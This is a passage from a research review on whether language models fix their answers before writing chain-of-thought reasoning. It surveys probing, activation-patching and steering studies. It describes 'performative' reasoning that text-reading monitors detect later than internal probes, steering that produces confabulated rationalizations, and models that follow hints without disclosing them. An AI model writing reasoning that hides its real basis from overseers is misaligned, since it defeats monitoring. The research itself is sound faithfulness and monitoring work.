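The fixed format puts the same kind of token at the same position in every chain. Kudo and colleagues could therefore train a separate linear probe for every combination of token position, layer and variable. Each probe takes one internal state $h$, computes a score for each digit from 0 to 9, and predicts the digit with the highest score:

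$$\hat{v} = \underset{d \in \{0,\dots,9\}}{\arg\max}\,(Wh + b)_d$$

The probe learns its weights $W$ and offsets $b$ from 10,000 problems and is tested on another 2,000. No arithmetic expression appears in both sets. Otherwise, the probe might learn to recognise "2 + 3" in the text and output 5, even if the model had not yet done the sum.

Kudo and colleagues treat a variable as computed at the first token position $t$ where the probe for the best layer $l$ is right more than 90 percent of the time:

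$$t^*(v) = \min\{\,t : \max_l \text{acc}(t, l, v) > 0.9\,\}$$

While Qwen 2.5-7B reads the question in the Level 3 example, the best probe for the final variable A is right 17.9 percent of the time. That is probably about what a probe would get by always guessing the most common digit, since five of the nine models score exactly 17.8 percent. If so, the states hold no usable information about A, even though the score is above the 10 percent expected from picking one of the ten digits at random.

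The model then copies out the two equations. The probe for B passes the threshold at token 16 of the chain, immediately before the model writes the 5 in "B = 5". The probe for A stays below the threshold until token 36, when the model has already written "A = 1 + 5" and is about to write the 6 in the closing equation, "A = 6". Its accuracy then reaches 100 percent, though one of the paper's tables gives 97.4 percent for the same case.

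All nine models follow this pattern at Level 3. Accuracy for A is between 18 and 26 percent before the chain and at least 93 percent during it. The order of the equations makes little difference. At Level 2, a model could calculate A and then B as it reads from left to right, but neither value passes the threshold before the chain starts.

It is less clear when the models compute the intermediate variable B. Before the chain begins, the probe for B is right about half the time in Qwen 2.5-7B and 67 percent of the time in Qwen 2.5-32B, so the models seem to do part of the first sum as they read the problem. Kudo and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.85 to 0.95 and got similar timings. A threshold of 0.5 would count B as computed before the chain in both models, but it would not change the conclusion about A.

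The Level 4 results suggest that this early work is not aimed at the final answer. Before the chain, the probe for the irrelevant variable C is right 44 percent of the time, almost as often as the probe for B, at 48 percent. Once the chain begins, accuracy rises to 100 percent for B and drops to 24 percent for C. The model apparently partly computes both sums before the chain, then finishes only the one it needs.

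The study's conclusion about these easy sums changed between versions. The abstract of the first version of *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024) reported that models solve simple subproblems before the chain and more complicated ones during it. The final version concludes that all the required calculations happen during the chain. If the earlier probes were trained and tested on overlapping expressions, that could explain the difference. The final results for B fall between the two descriptions. Both versions agree that calculations with several steps, which matter most for the final answer, happen during the chain.

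A model can also write a wrong value even when a probe has detected the correct one earlier in the chain. This was often the case when Llama 3.2-3B made mistakes at Level 3. In one example, B should have been 4, but the model wrote 0. Kudo and colleagues suggest that the model may confuse a computed digit with one from the question, though they leave this for future work.

### Swapping the states behind the answer

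A readable value is not necessarily one that the model uses. To test use, Kudo and colleagues applied activation patching to Qwen 2.5-7B at Level 3. Take two problems:

- A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 4, where A is 7.
- A = 2 + B, B = 1 + 3, where A is 6.

The researchers copy some of the internal states from the first run into the second and check whether the second run now gives 7. They copy states from one equation and four layers at a time. The text of the second chain does not change, and the model generates only the next digit.

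Patching states in the chain often changes the final answer, while patching states in the question rarely does. The researchers also tested two digits earlier in the chain. In terms of the original example, the results were:

| Digit the model is about to write | Where patching changes it | Where patching has almost no effect |
|---|---|---|
| The 5 in "B = 5" | "B = 2 + 3" in the chain | "B = 2 + 3" in the question |
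| The 5 in "A = 1 + 5" | "B = 5" in the chain | "B = 2 + 3" in the question or the chain |
| The 6 in "A = 6" | "A = 1 + 5" in the chain | The question |

(Patching the equation that the model is in the middle of writing also works.)

In the first row, replacing the states at the question's second equation did not change what this model wrote for B, even though the probe could partly read B there. The second row suggests that when the model uses B again, it takes the 5 from where it last wrote it instead of repeating the sum.

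Each digit depends on the most recent equation that contains the necessary information. Kudo and colleagues call this recency bias. It may also help explain why small Qwen models follow a wrong last line, since in a normal chain the latest statement of a value is the right one to use.

The pattern is strongest in the Qwen family. In the other families, and in Qwen 2.5-Math-7B, patching the question had a weak effect on the value of B, so those models may make some use of what they compute while reading the question.

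Keeping the text fixed limits what the experiment can show. By the time the model has to produce the 6, "A = 1 + 5" is already in the text, so it would be surprising if the question still had much influence. States in the question might have had their effect earlier, by determining what the model wrote in the chain. Kudo and colleagues place that possibility outside the scope of their study. The main evidence against it is that the probes did not detect A before the chain, but these probes are linear and could miss a more complicated encoding.

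Kudo and colleagues conclude that the chain faithfully reflects the computation, and for these problems that still seems right. In Qwen 2.5-7B, A was not readable before the chain, and changing the states in the question did not change the answer. If the model had worked out A in advance and written the steps for show, at least one of those results should have been different.

### How many steps ahead the answer is readable

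Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, asked the same question across 12 tasks. They studied Qwen3-32B, which can write long chains without further training, and Qwen 2.5-7B after reinforcement learning on those tasks. They expected the second model to reason more decisively, so they treated its results as an upper limit on how early an answer could appear.

Their probe, called Tele-Lens, passes an internal state $h$ through a small trained network and then through the model's own output layer $L$, which they keep unchanged:

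$$p = \text{softmax}\big(\text{GeLU}(hA)\,B\,L\big)$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are trained matrices, and GeLU is a standard nonlinear function that lets the probe detect more than a linear probe could. The probe outputs a probability for each possible answer.

The clearest case is Parity, which asks whether a given digit occurs an even or an odd number of times in a sequence. The printed example has 41 digits, and both models count through them in their chains. After the second-to-last digit, the probe gave the correct answer a probability of 0.51, no better than chance. After the last digit, the probability was 0.97 for the trained model and 0.94 for Qwen3-32B.

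The question contains the full sequence, so with one digit left to count, a model is one small step from the answer. The probe found no sign that either model had taken that step in advance. The jump at the end also shows that the probe can detect the answer when it is present, which makes the earlier failures stronger evidence that the answer was not there yet.

In a second task, Cycle, the models must determine whether a path connects two points in a network. In the examples Xu and colleagues trace, the answer becomes readable only once the chain has followed a complete path or loop. Without a chain, both models do little better than guessing on Parity and Cycle.

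The states predict little else about the rest of the chain:

- **The next words.** For the trained model, the correct token is among the probe's top five guesses more than half the time for the next two tokens, and accuracy generally falls further ahead. Tasks with very regular chains, such as Parity, are the exception.
- **The length of the chain.** States at the start predict this well only on Parity and on a task about sums of number sequences. Chain length on both tasks follows the length of the input, so the probe can simply use that. It does much worse on Cycle, where chain length depends on the path.

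On questions that depend mostly on knowledge, such as commonsense questions and the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, the probe does find an early signal. But on almost every task, this signal is less accurate than the model's answer without a chain of thought. Xu and colleagues conclude that it is a rough impression of the answer and not the result of reasoning planned in advance. Some of the difference in accuracy may come from the probe, because it reads only one state at a time while a direct answer can draw on all of them.

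Xu and colleagues also used the signal to decide when to skip the chain. If the probe was very confident within the first five tokens, Qwen3-32B answered directly. This happened on 16 percent of the commonsense questions, 12 percent of MMLU and none of the Parity problems. The average across tasks was only 2.8 percent, and accuracy barely fell. Under this strict rule, the start of a chain seldom gave enough information to skip the rest.

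### Problems chosen to need steps

The clearest results come from synthetic problems that the researchers chose because they seemed to require step-by-step work. Parity is an extreme case, because transformers are known to struggle with it in a single pass. If a model cannot compute an answer without a chain, the answer will not be readable before the chain, so the choice of task partly explains why the answer appears late.

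The equation problems are easier than that. Kudo and colleagues meant them to require a chain, but they also ran Level 3 with worked examples that showed fewer steps or none. For Qwen 2.5-7B, the results were:

| Format of the worked examples | Problems solved | Probe accuracy for A before the model writes | Probe accuracy for B before the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full chain | 100% | 17.9% | 50.5% |
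| Results only (B = 5, A = 6) | 99.5% | 34.8% | 69.7% |
| Answer only (A = 6) | 77.8% | 40.8% | 69.1% |

The model could solve more than three quarters of these problems without writing any steps. It seems to do more of the work while reading when the format leaves less room for it later. So the late appearance of A in the main experiment reflects the format as well as the difficulty of the problem. When the format calls for six equations, the model can do each sum as it writes the equation. Solving a problem without a chain therefore does not prove that the model commits early when it writes one, which partly defends Garcia's low figures.

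Results are less clear for natural word problems. Mehrafarin and colleagues patched single states from GSM8K chains into runs where the model had to answer directly. Some of these states led the model to the correct answer, even when the original chain had ended in a wrong one. Useful states tended to appear early in the chain, which seems to conflict with Garcia's finding that almost nothing is available after the first step.

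Both results can hold if the early states contain information about how to approach the problem but not the answer. States from words such as verbs and names more often led the model to write out correct reasoning, while states from mathematical tokens more often made it jump towards an answer, and those attempts rarely succeeded. An early state might therefore help by settling which quantities matter and how they relate, before the model does the calculation.

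Xu and colleagues also included GSM8K, but they turned it into multiple choice, with wrong options written by GPT-4.1. A model can sometimes rule out options without finishing the calculation, so this version is not a close check on Garcia's test. The arithmetic results also don't carry over to questions that a model can answer from memory, where it may have the answer from the start. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso report in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* that instruction-trained models often determine their answer before writing any reasoning.

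## Yes-or-no questions: the answer can be read before the reasoning

Questions with two possible answers give a very different result from arithmetic. Cox and colleagues tested five instruction-trained models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. On most of the tasks, a simple probe could predict the final answer before the model wrote any reasoning.

There were four tasks:

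- **Anachronisms:** does a sentence about a historical event include something from the wrong period, such as an iPhone at Iwo Jima?
- **Social judgments:** is an action, such as telling on people, appropriate?
- **Sports:** is a sentence such as "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" plausible?
- **Logical deduction:** is a statement about the order of several objects consistent with the clues?

### A probe at the last token before the chain

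Each prompt has four worked examples with reasoning and ends with "Let's think step by step:". The probe is the direction $w$ introduced earlier, the average "yes" state minus the average "no" state, here computed from 500 training questions. It scores a new question by how closely the internal state $x$ at the final colon points in that direction:

$$s = \cos(x, w) = \frac{x \cdot w}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert w \rVert}$$

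The prompt lists "yes" and "no" as options A and B in random order. The probe predicts "yes" or "no" rather than the letter, so it can't succeed by detecting a preference for A.

Cox and colleagues report the results as AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question that the model went on to answer "yes" than to a randomly chosen one that it answered "no". A probe that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

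The results on 500 test questions per task, as ranges across the five models, were:

| Task | Probe AUC | Effect of the chain on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988 to 1.000 | −10 to +12 points |
| Social judgments | 0.993 to 0.998 | −1 to +3 points |
| Sports | 0.808 to 0.961 | +7 to +11 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 to 0.878 | 0 to +24 points |

(Each AUC is for the model's best layer. The researchers seem to have picked that layer on the same test questions, so the figures may be slightly high.)

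The answer is easiest to read on the tasks where reasoning helps least. Averaged over the five models, the chain adds about 1 point on anachronisms and nothing on social judgments, compared with 9 points on sports and 10 on logical deduction. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models work out their answers to the logic questions during the chain. This conclusion agrees with the arithmetic results.

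Within logical deduction, the pattern is reversed. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from its chain, 24 points, and had the highest AUC, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest. So how much a chain helps only roughly predicts whether a probe will find the answer early.

A low AUC doesn't prove that the model needed its chain either. When the researchers replaced the chain with an ellipsis, Qwen 2.5-1.5B and 3B kept all 50 of their correct logic answers, although the AUC was only about 0.7 for both. These models could apparently finish computing the answer in the pass that produced it, after the point where the probe reads.

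Gemma 2 9B showed the opposite pattern on the sports questions. Its AUC was 0.956, but it changed 52 percent of its correct answers when an ellipsis replaced the chain. The ellipsis probably caused some of these changes, because the model got 78 percent of the sports questions right when the prompt asked for no reasoning.

### What the probe detects

The probe appears to predict the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. Gemma 2 2B got 23 percent of the anachronism questions wrong when it used a chain of thought, yet the probe predicted its answers with an AUC of 0.997. A probe that detected only the correct answer would have scored around 0.8. This evidence would be weaker if many of the errors were replies that the researchers could not parse.

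To see what the direction represents, Cox and colleagues passed it through each model's output layer and looked at which words it favoured. Many were gibberish, but some clearly fit the task, such as "impossible" for anachronisms and "unacceptable" for social judgments. They suggest that the direction represents a general concept, such as implausibility, which determines the answer to the question. On this view, the model has no separate internal label meaning "my answer is no".

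A classifier given only the question's text might also predict the model's answers quite well, since an iPhone in a sentence about the Second World War is easy to spot. Cox and colleagues compare their probes with chance, not with such a classifier.

Even a two-way choice isn't always settled before the chain of thought. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied whether Qwen3-8B would speak or stay silent in a group conversation. They warn that text can leak into probe results. Under controlled probing, the decision became readable during the chain. In a version fine-tuned to decide without reasoning, the decision was already readable at the prompt.

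### An early answer that text can overturn

The edits to the chain show how firmly the models held their early answers. For each model and task, Cox and colleagues took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly. They then either removed the chain or replaced it with a misleading one. The share of answers that changed was:

| Task | Ellipsis in place of the chain | Misleading chain |
|---|---|---|
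| Anachronisms | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social judgments | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The anachronism row is the earlier example of models that settle on an answer early and still follow a misleading text. The probe could predict their answers almost perfectly before the chain of thought, which is evidence that they settle early.

The misleading chains changed the models' answers even though they had no answer line to copy. GPT-5 wrote them by making small edits to the model's own reasoning, such as adding a negation. It was told to imply the opposite answer without stating it. These models followed the wrong steps, unlike Garcia's small models, which often followed a wrong last line over correct steps.

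Social judgments were just as readable in advance but much harder to overturn, so a high AUC doesn't indicate how easily contrary text will change an answer. The content of the chain may matter more. A false claim about when something was invented gives the model a new premise to reason from, while a weak argument that a kind act is wrong may be easier to reject.

### Steering towards the opposite answer

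To test whether the direction $w$ can also influence the answer, Cox and colleagues took questions the models had answered correctly and steered the models towards the opposite answer. They steered at one layer, for every token the model wrote, and increased the strength in steps of 2 until it reached 20 or they could no longer parse the replies.

As a control for general disruption, they also pushed in random directions on 50 questions per task.

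Steering along the probe direction flipped more answers than steering along a random one in every model and task. In the smaller models, however, random steering also flipped many answers, usually levelling off at around half. Cox and colleagues point out that a model reduced to guessing would change its answer half the time on a yes-or-no question. The contrast was clearest in the larger models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, because random steering flipped far fewer of their answers.

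The effect is hard to sum up in one number because it depends on how strong the steering is. Cox and colleagues write in the abstract on the conference website that steering flips the answer in over half of cases, but in the paper's own abstract they write only that it "often" does.

### Invented premises and conclusions that don't follow

When steering produced a wrong answer, the reasoning above it tended to go wrong in recognisable ways. Cox and colleagues focus on two:

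- **Confabulation:** the model states something false that supports the steered answer. The sentence "Lionel Messi shot a free throw" is implausible because Messi is a footballer. In the printed example, the unsteered model gives a true premise about Messi and answers correctly. After a push towards "yes" at strength 8, it writes that Messi is a basketball player and then gives the wrong answer.
- **Non-entailment:** the model states true premises and draws a conclusion that doesn't follow. In one case, the clues say that limes are the cheapest fruit on a stand. Gemma 2 2B repeats this correctly, then decides that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" is implausible.

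A confabulated chain is hard for a human reader to catch because the argument is valid, and only someone who knows the facts can see the mistake. Non-entailment is easier to catch because the answer contradicts the text directly above it.

GPT-5-mini checked a random sample of 200 steered chains for false premises and for conclusions that didn't follow. It found both faults in 108 chains, a combination Cox and colleagues call hallucination. It labelled 47 as confabulation, meaning only a false premise, and 40 as non-entailment, meaning only a conclusion that didn't follow. It labelled the remaining five as sound reasoning, which must be a mistake because every answer in the sample was wrong.

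When GPT-5-mini classified the same 200 chains again, 81.5 percent kept their label. It relabeled 11 of the 40 non-entailment cases as hallucinations, so the distinction between these two categories is fairly unclear.

The high share of hallucinations weakens one of the paper's arguments. Cox and colleagues cite the coherence of confabulated chains as evidence that steering changes the answer without destroying the model's ability to reason. This holds for the 47 confabulated cases, but more than half of the sample contained both false statements and a conclusion that didn't follow, which looks more like general damage. Hallucinations became more common with stronger steering, so weak steering gives better evidence.

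### Does steering show that the answer came first?

The probe finds the direction before the chain, and steering along that direction changes the answer. The argument that an answer exists before the chain and drives the result combines these two findings. But the steering happens while the model is writing, so it doesn't test whether the state before the chain affects the answer.

If researchers added a direction meaning "plausible" to every token a model wrote after the colon, the model might answer "yes" even if it had not computed an answer about the Messi sentence by that point. The result would look the same as if they had overturned an existing answer.

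Cox and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They also steer the tokens of the final answer, so part of the effect may come from making the word "yes" more likely at the end. They argue that the non-entailment cases show an influence on the answer that bypasses the written reasoning. The influence does seem to bypass the reasoning, but directly steering the last few tokens would have the same result. The confabulation cases are better evidence that the direction has a broader meaning, because in them steering also changes what the model writes before its answer.

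Stopping the steering just before the answer phrase would separate these effects, but Cox and colleagues leave that to future work. That experiment would still not show that the model had an answer before it wrote the chain. To test that, researchers could change only the state at the final colon, let the model write its chain undisturbed, and check whether the answer flips. The steering results so far show that the direction can affect the answer, but not that the model normally uses it to carry an early answer through the chain.

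### Mixed results in reasoning models

All five models in the main experiments write short chains and had no special training in reasoning. Cox and colleagues also tested one reasoning model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. The probe's AUC was above 0.9 on anachronisms. On the other tasks, it was considerably lower than in the smaller models. Steering flipped hardly any more answers than a random push, even on anachronisms. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning makes the answer depend more on the chain.

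Other results make that explanation less certain. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how reasoning models decide whether to call an external tool, such as a weather service. Probes predicted the decision before the model began reasoning, with an AUC above 0.90 in Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on both benchmarks tested. Probes also predicted the decision well in GPT-OSS 20B, so Cox and colleagues' weak probe results for that model may depend on the tasks they chose.

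The failure to steer GPT-OSS 20B may come from the method. The model uses a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network is active for each token. Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their steering experiments because they thought this design needed a different technique.

In the two models they did steer, the strongest push flipped between 11 and 79 percent of decisions, depending on the model, benchmark and direction. A push taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none. The chains often contained rationalizations for the new decision. In one case, a user asked to "play baby Shark" when the only tool available was a volume control. The unsteered model explained that it couldn't play songs, but the steered one set the volume to 100.

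This study has the same gap as the Messi experiment, since the push continued throughout the reasoning. The decision may also be predictable from the prompt, because the list of tools is sometimes empty or unsuitable for the request.

A model's internal states before the chain can also help predict how it will reason. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring one option. The models sometimes switched to the hinted option and wrote a justification that didn't mention the hint. Probes applied before the chain began predicted this behaviour about as well as a language model that read the whole chain.

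### Answers that are not yes or no

A probe for a yes-or-no answer only has to tell yes from no. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) set a harder test by looking for the answer word itself. They used lenses, which translate an internal state into the words it makes most likely. The logit lens applies the model's own output layer directly to the state. The Jacobian lens also accounts for how later layers usually transform the state. Neither lens needs training on examples of the answers.

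The researchers gave Gemma 3 4B 400 questions to answer step by step and kept the 258 that it got right. They counted an answer as readable if a lens ranked it first, at any layer, for any token before the reasoning. As a control, they looked for a plausible wrong answer in the same way. The results from the two lenses were:

| Type of question | Correct answer readable before the chain | Wrong answer readable |
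|---|---|---|
| Retrieval (one fact) | 89–92% | at most 5% |
| Multi-hop (two linked facts) | 39–43% | at most 5% |
| Serial (deduction or tracking changes) | 53–63% | at most 5% |
| Ordering (arranging objects from clues) | 5–7% | 16–20% |

The low figure for ordering matches the result from Cox and colleagues, whose logical deduction task comes from the same collection of puzzles. The serial figure is more surprising, because probes found nothing before the chain in the arithmetic results. So an answer can appear early even when the question takes several steps of reasoning. It may matter more whether the steps fit into one pass through the layers than how many there are.

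Zahedi and colleagues did not edit the model's internal states in this experiment, so they can't say whether the model used the early answers. Another of their experiments gives a reason not to assume it did. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, "Texas" was readable both at the word "Dallas" and at the end of the prompt. Over a set of such questions about US cities, swapping in a different state at the city's name led the model to give that state's capital 92 percent of the time, compared with at most 8 percent when the swap was made at the end of the prompt.

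In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) examined a question whose likely early answer is wrong, which is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Across 210 replies, Qwen3-8B recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times. Nine of the 10 correct replies came when the model could reason at length, but even then it recommended walking at least 85 percent of the time.

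Jo examined the model with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal states. Just before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" for 15 of 22 replies, compared with 4 of 23 readings on unrelated prompts.

This is weak evidence of an answer fixed before the reasoning. In the replies with long reasoning, the reading came after most of that reasoning. At the very start of the reply, "walk" appeared in only 6 of 16 cases, too few to rule out chance. The oracle also gave "walk" for five of the six replies that went on to recommend driving. Jo suggests that long reasoning occasionally overrides a default of walking, but if so, the reading still didn't predict the final answer. The method is also fragile. In a check on text where the model had already said "walk", the oracle was right 11 times out of 16 when asked to choose between walking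 and driving, but only twice when asked an open question.

Stronger evidence comes from making a forecasting model answer without reasoning first. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter model trained to predict real events, such as where a court hearing would take place. An empty reasoning block forced the model to answer at once. Its forced answer matched the most common answer from 10 runs with full reasoning on 67 percent of the test questions. On two sets of news questions unlike its training data, the figures were 64 and 56 percent.

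The reasoning didn't necessarily cause the mismatch on the remaining third of the test questions. In the smaller 8-billion-parameter version, fewer than two thirds of runs with full reasoning gave the model's own most common answer, so some of the mismatch in the larger model could be the same kind of variation between runs.

Reasoning raised the larger model's accuracy by only 1.9 points on the test set. It mostly made the model more certain of the answer it already favoured. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4 percent of the time and kept the same wrong answer 72 percent of the time. (The study also reports an AUC of about 0.76 for a probe before the chain, but this was in the smaller model, and the probe predicted whether the forecast would be correct, not what it would be.)

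Sarfati and colleagues had the model skip its reasoning and answer immediately when one answer clearly dominated the forced answers. This cut the number of generated tokens by 30 to 47 percent with no measurable loss of accuracy. On the questions where the forced answers were most spread out, full reasoning only raised accuracy from 9 to 13 percent. The prompts for those questions rarely contained the correct answer, so the problem was probably missing information more than too little reasoning.

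## Large reasoning models: what the states reveal before the text does

Large reasoning models can write for pages before answering, often going over the same options several times. Boppana and colleagues studied two of them, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion), to see whether the final answer could be read from the internal states before the text revealed it. On easy questions it often could, and they call the reasoning written after that point performative.

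The experiments used two benchmarks of multiple-choice questions with four options each, so a probe only has to choose between A, B, C and D. MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of MMLU, whose questions cover 57 subjects and mostly test recall. GPQA-Diamond contains 198 of the harder GPQA science questions, which usually take several steps to answer.

### Three predictions from a partial chain

The researchers split each chain into paragraphs, which they treat as steps. At any point in the chain, three methods predict the answer that the model will eventually give:

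- **Attention probe:** a small classifier reads the internal states for the text so far.
- **Forced answering:** the researchers cut the chain and compare the probabilities that the model gives to the four letters.
- **Text-reading monitor:** another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the question and the partial chain. It names the option that the reasoning model seems to be heading for, or replies "N/A" if the text gives no clear sign.

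Boppana and colleagues define performativity as the gap in accuracy between the monitor and either of the other two methods. If the probe predicts the answer well before the monitor does, the states contain information about the answer that the text does not yet show.

The size of this gap depends partly on the instructions given to the monitor, Gemini: don't solve the question, treat a review of the options as neutral, and reply "N/A" rather than guess too early. Without such instructions, Gemini could answer many of the questions from its own knowledge. But a less cautious monitor might have spotted the answer sooner, narrowing the gap.

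### Why the probe pools many tokens

The attention probe takes a weighted average of the states at all tokens so far. If $h_t$ is the state at token $t$ in one layer and there are $T$ tokens, the probe computes:

$$a_t = \frac{\exp(w_q \cdot h_t)}{\sum_{s=1}^{T} \exp(w_q \cdot h_s)}, \qquad z = W_v \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t h_t$$

The learned vector $w_q$ determines each token's weight $a_t$, and the weights add up to 1. The learned matrix $W_v$ turns the weighted average into four scores $z$, one per option, which a softmax converts into probabilities. The researchers trained one probe per layer on MMLU chains cut at random lengths and report the best layer.

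For DeepSeek-R1, the probe matched the model's final answer 88 percent of the time on held-out MMLU questions, averaged over all positions in the chain. A linear probe that reads one token at a time matched it only 32 percent of the time, barely above chance.

Linear probes worked for Cox and colleagues and for Kudo and colleagues because each probe always read the same position in a fixed format. Here, one probe has to work at every token of a long, irregular chain. Pooling helps because the answer apparently isn't readable at every comma and connecting word.

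The contrast between the two probes may be exaggerated, because the researchers tuned the training settings for the attention probe and reused them for the linear probe. These settings matter a great deal, since even the attention probe fell to 25.5 percent when its learning rate was too low.

The attention probe is probably too simple to be answering the questions itself. It consists of a weighted average and one matrix, which leave little room for working out the answer to a history question. The researchers also tested this possibility by training another probe on random labels, and it scored 28 percent. That result is weak evidence, because a probe trained on random labels would fail on new questions whether or not the original probe was answering them itself.

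Because the probe pools all the states up to the current point, it may still rely on the same few tokens near the start even late in the chain. Constant high confidence therefore doesn't prove that the later states still contain the answer.

(Attention probes are recent. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) credits the first version to a 2025 paper by Kantamneni and colleagues, and gives a cheap way to update the weighted average as each token arrives.)

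### The performativity rate

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were fairly accurate from the beginning, while the monitor was much less accurate at first but caught up. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started with much lower accuracy and improved gradually.

To put a number on this, Boppana and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each method's accuracy over the chain and compare the slopes:

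$$\text{performativity rate} = |\Delta_{\text{probe}} - \Delta_{\text{monitor}}|$$

Here $\Delta$ is the average slope. Suppose the probe rises from 80 to 95 percent over a chain and the monitor rises from 20 to 90 percent. The gains are 0.15 and 0.70, so the rate is 0.55. That is also the amount by which the gap shrinks, from 60 points to 5. The researchers calculated the rate for forced answering in the same way:

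| Model and benchmark | Probe against monitor | Forced answering against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

They conclude that the models reason genuinely on hard questions and often performatively on easy ones. That conclusion fits DeepSeek-R1 better than GPT-OSS, whose rate of performative reasoning on GPQA-Diamond is more than half its rate on MMLU.

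The rate also misses any gap that stays constant. If the probe were 30 points ahead of the monitor throughout, the slopes would be equal and the rate would be zero. DeepSeek-R1's rate of 0.012 therefore doesn't mean that its GPQA answers were unreadable at the start. On about 60 percent of the questions, the probe, forced answering or both were right at that point, whereas at least one of two independent random guesses would be right 44 percent of the time.

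The probes used on GPQA-Diamond were trained only on MMLU chains, which could have made the answers look less readable than they were. Further training on GPQA questions made no difference, but it used only about 20 of them. Forced answering needs no training and shows the same contrast between the benchmarks, so the choice of probe is unlikely to explain that contrast.

### Difficulty and model size

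MMLU and GPQA-Diamond differ in more than difficulty. A cleaner comparison gives the same questions to models of different ability. Boppana and colleagues did this on MMLU with four Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces. Average probe accuracy rose with size:

| Model | Probe accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|
| Distilled 1.5B | 55% |
| Distilled 7B | 64% |
| Distilled 14B | 72% |
| Distilled 32B | 73% |
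| DeepSeek-R1 671B | 88% |

The smaller models also had a smaller gap between probe and monitor, especially in the first half of the chain. This is probably because a large model can recall many of these answers immediately, while a small one has to work them out. So the same question can produce mostly performative reasoning in one model and mostly useful reasoning in another.

The models in this comparison differ in training as well as size. DeepSeek-R1 learned its reasoning through reinforcement learning, while the smaller models learned by imitating its traces. For the 14B and 32B models, the probes worked in some layers but failed in most others. The researchers suspect unstable training, which could have lowered the scores.

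In those two models, forced answers also became less accurate in the second half of the chain. The researchers suggest that an interrupted model may give an answer based on whatever it is working on at that moment. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* found a sharper drop in accuracy in Olmo 3 7B, an open model, on sums with four or six digits. Many answers were correct when the model had to reply at once, but accuracy fell after the first few steps and recovered only near the end. A wrong forced answer in the middle of a chain therefore doesn't show that the model never had the right one.

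### A recalled term and a Python question

Two MMLU traces from DeepSeek-R1 illustrate the difference between performative and genuine reasoning. The question in the first is what people meant by "New World Order". The probe's confidence in option B is above 90 percent as soon as the prompt ends, and it doesn't change while the model writes that it needs to recall the term and then goes through all four options three times.

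The second question is what a line of code prints in Python 3. The code uses `print` without parentheses, which works in Python 2 but causes an error in Python 3. The probe leans towards option B, which fits Python 2, and its confidence reaches 90 percent once the trace has gone through the options. At step 38, the trace reaches the difference between the two versions, and the text and the probe then both move to option C.

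Boppana and colleagues present the Python trace as genuine reasoning, and it clearly is. But it also shows a problem with their definition, which treats the steps after an early, nearly certain and correct prediction as performative. In this trace, the probe assigned 90 percent confidence to an answer that the model later abandoned. Someone watching the probe at that moment could not have known whether the remaining steps would matter, so steps can safely be called performative only after the answer has turned out not to change.

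### Words of doubt

Reasoning traces often include phrases like "Wait" or "Let me reconsider". If these were just a learned style, they should be equally common whether or not the model is certain. To test this, Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark every step that expressed backtracking, a sudden realization or reconsideration. They then separated out the MMLU traces in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90 percent or higher throughout. These made up 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 traces and 124 of GPT-OSS's 514.

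The number of marked steps per 100 was:

| Type of step | DeepSeek-R1, steadily confident | DeepSeek-R1, other traces | GPT-OSS, steadily confident | GPT-OSS, other traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 1.5 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| Realization | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Backtracking | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| All three | 2.0 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 9.6 |

Expressions of doubt are about half as frequent when the probe is steadily confident, so they carry some information about the model's uncertainty. But a twofold difference doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe. DeepSeek-R1's overall rate of 3.8 per 100 steps implies that roughly one in seven of its marked steps came from a steadily confident trace.

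The timing within a trace is even less clear. The researchers checked whether a marked step was more likely in the 10 steps after the probe's confidence jumped by 20 points. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were twice as likely after a jump as otherwise. On GPQA-Diamond this pattern disappeared, and for GPT-OSS it reversed. The results also changed substantially with the window length and threshold. A reader who sees "Wait" can suspect that the model is unsure about the question, but can't assume that its answer has just shifted.

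### Stopping when the probe is confident

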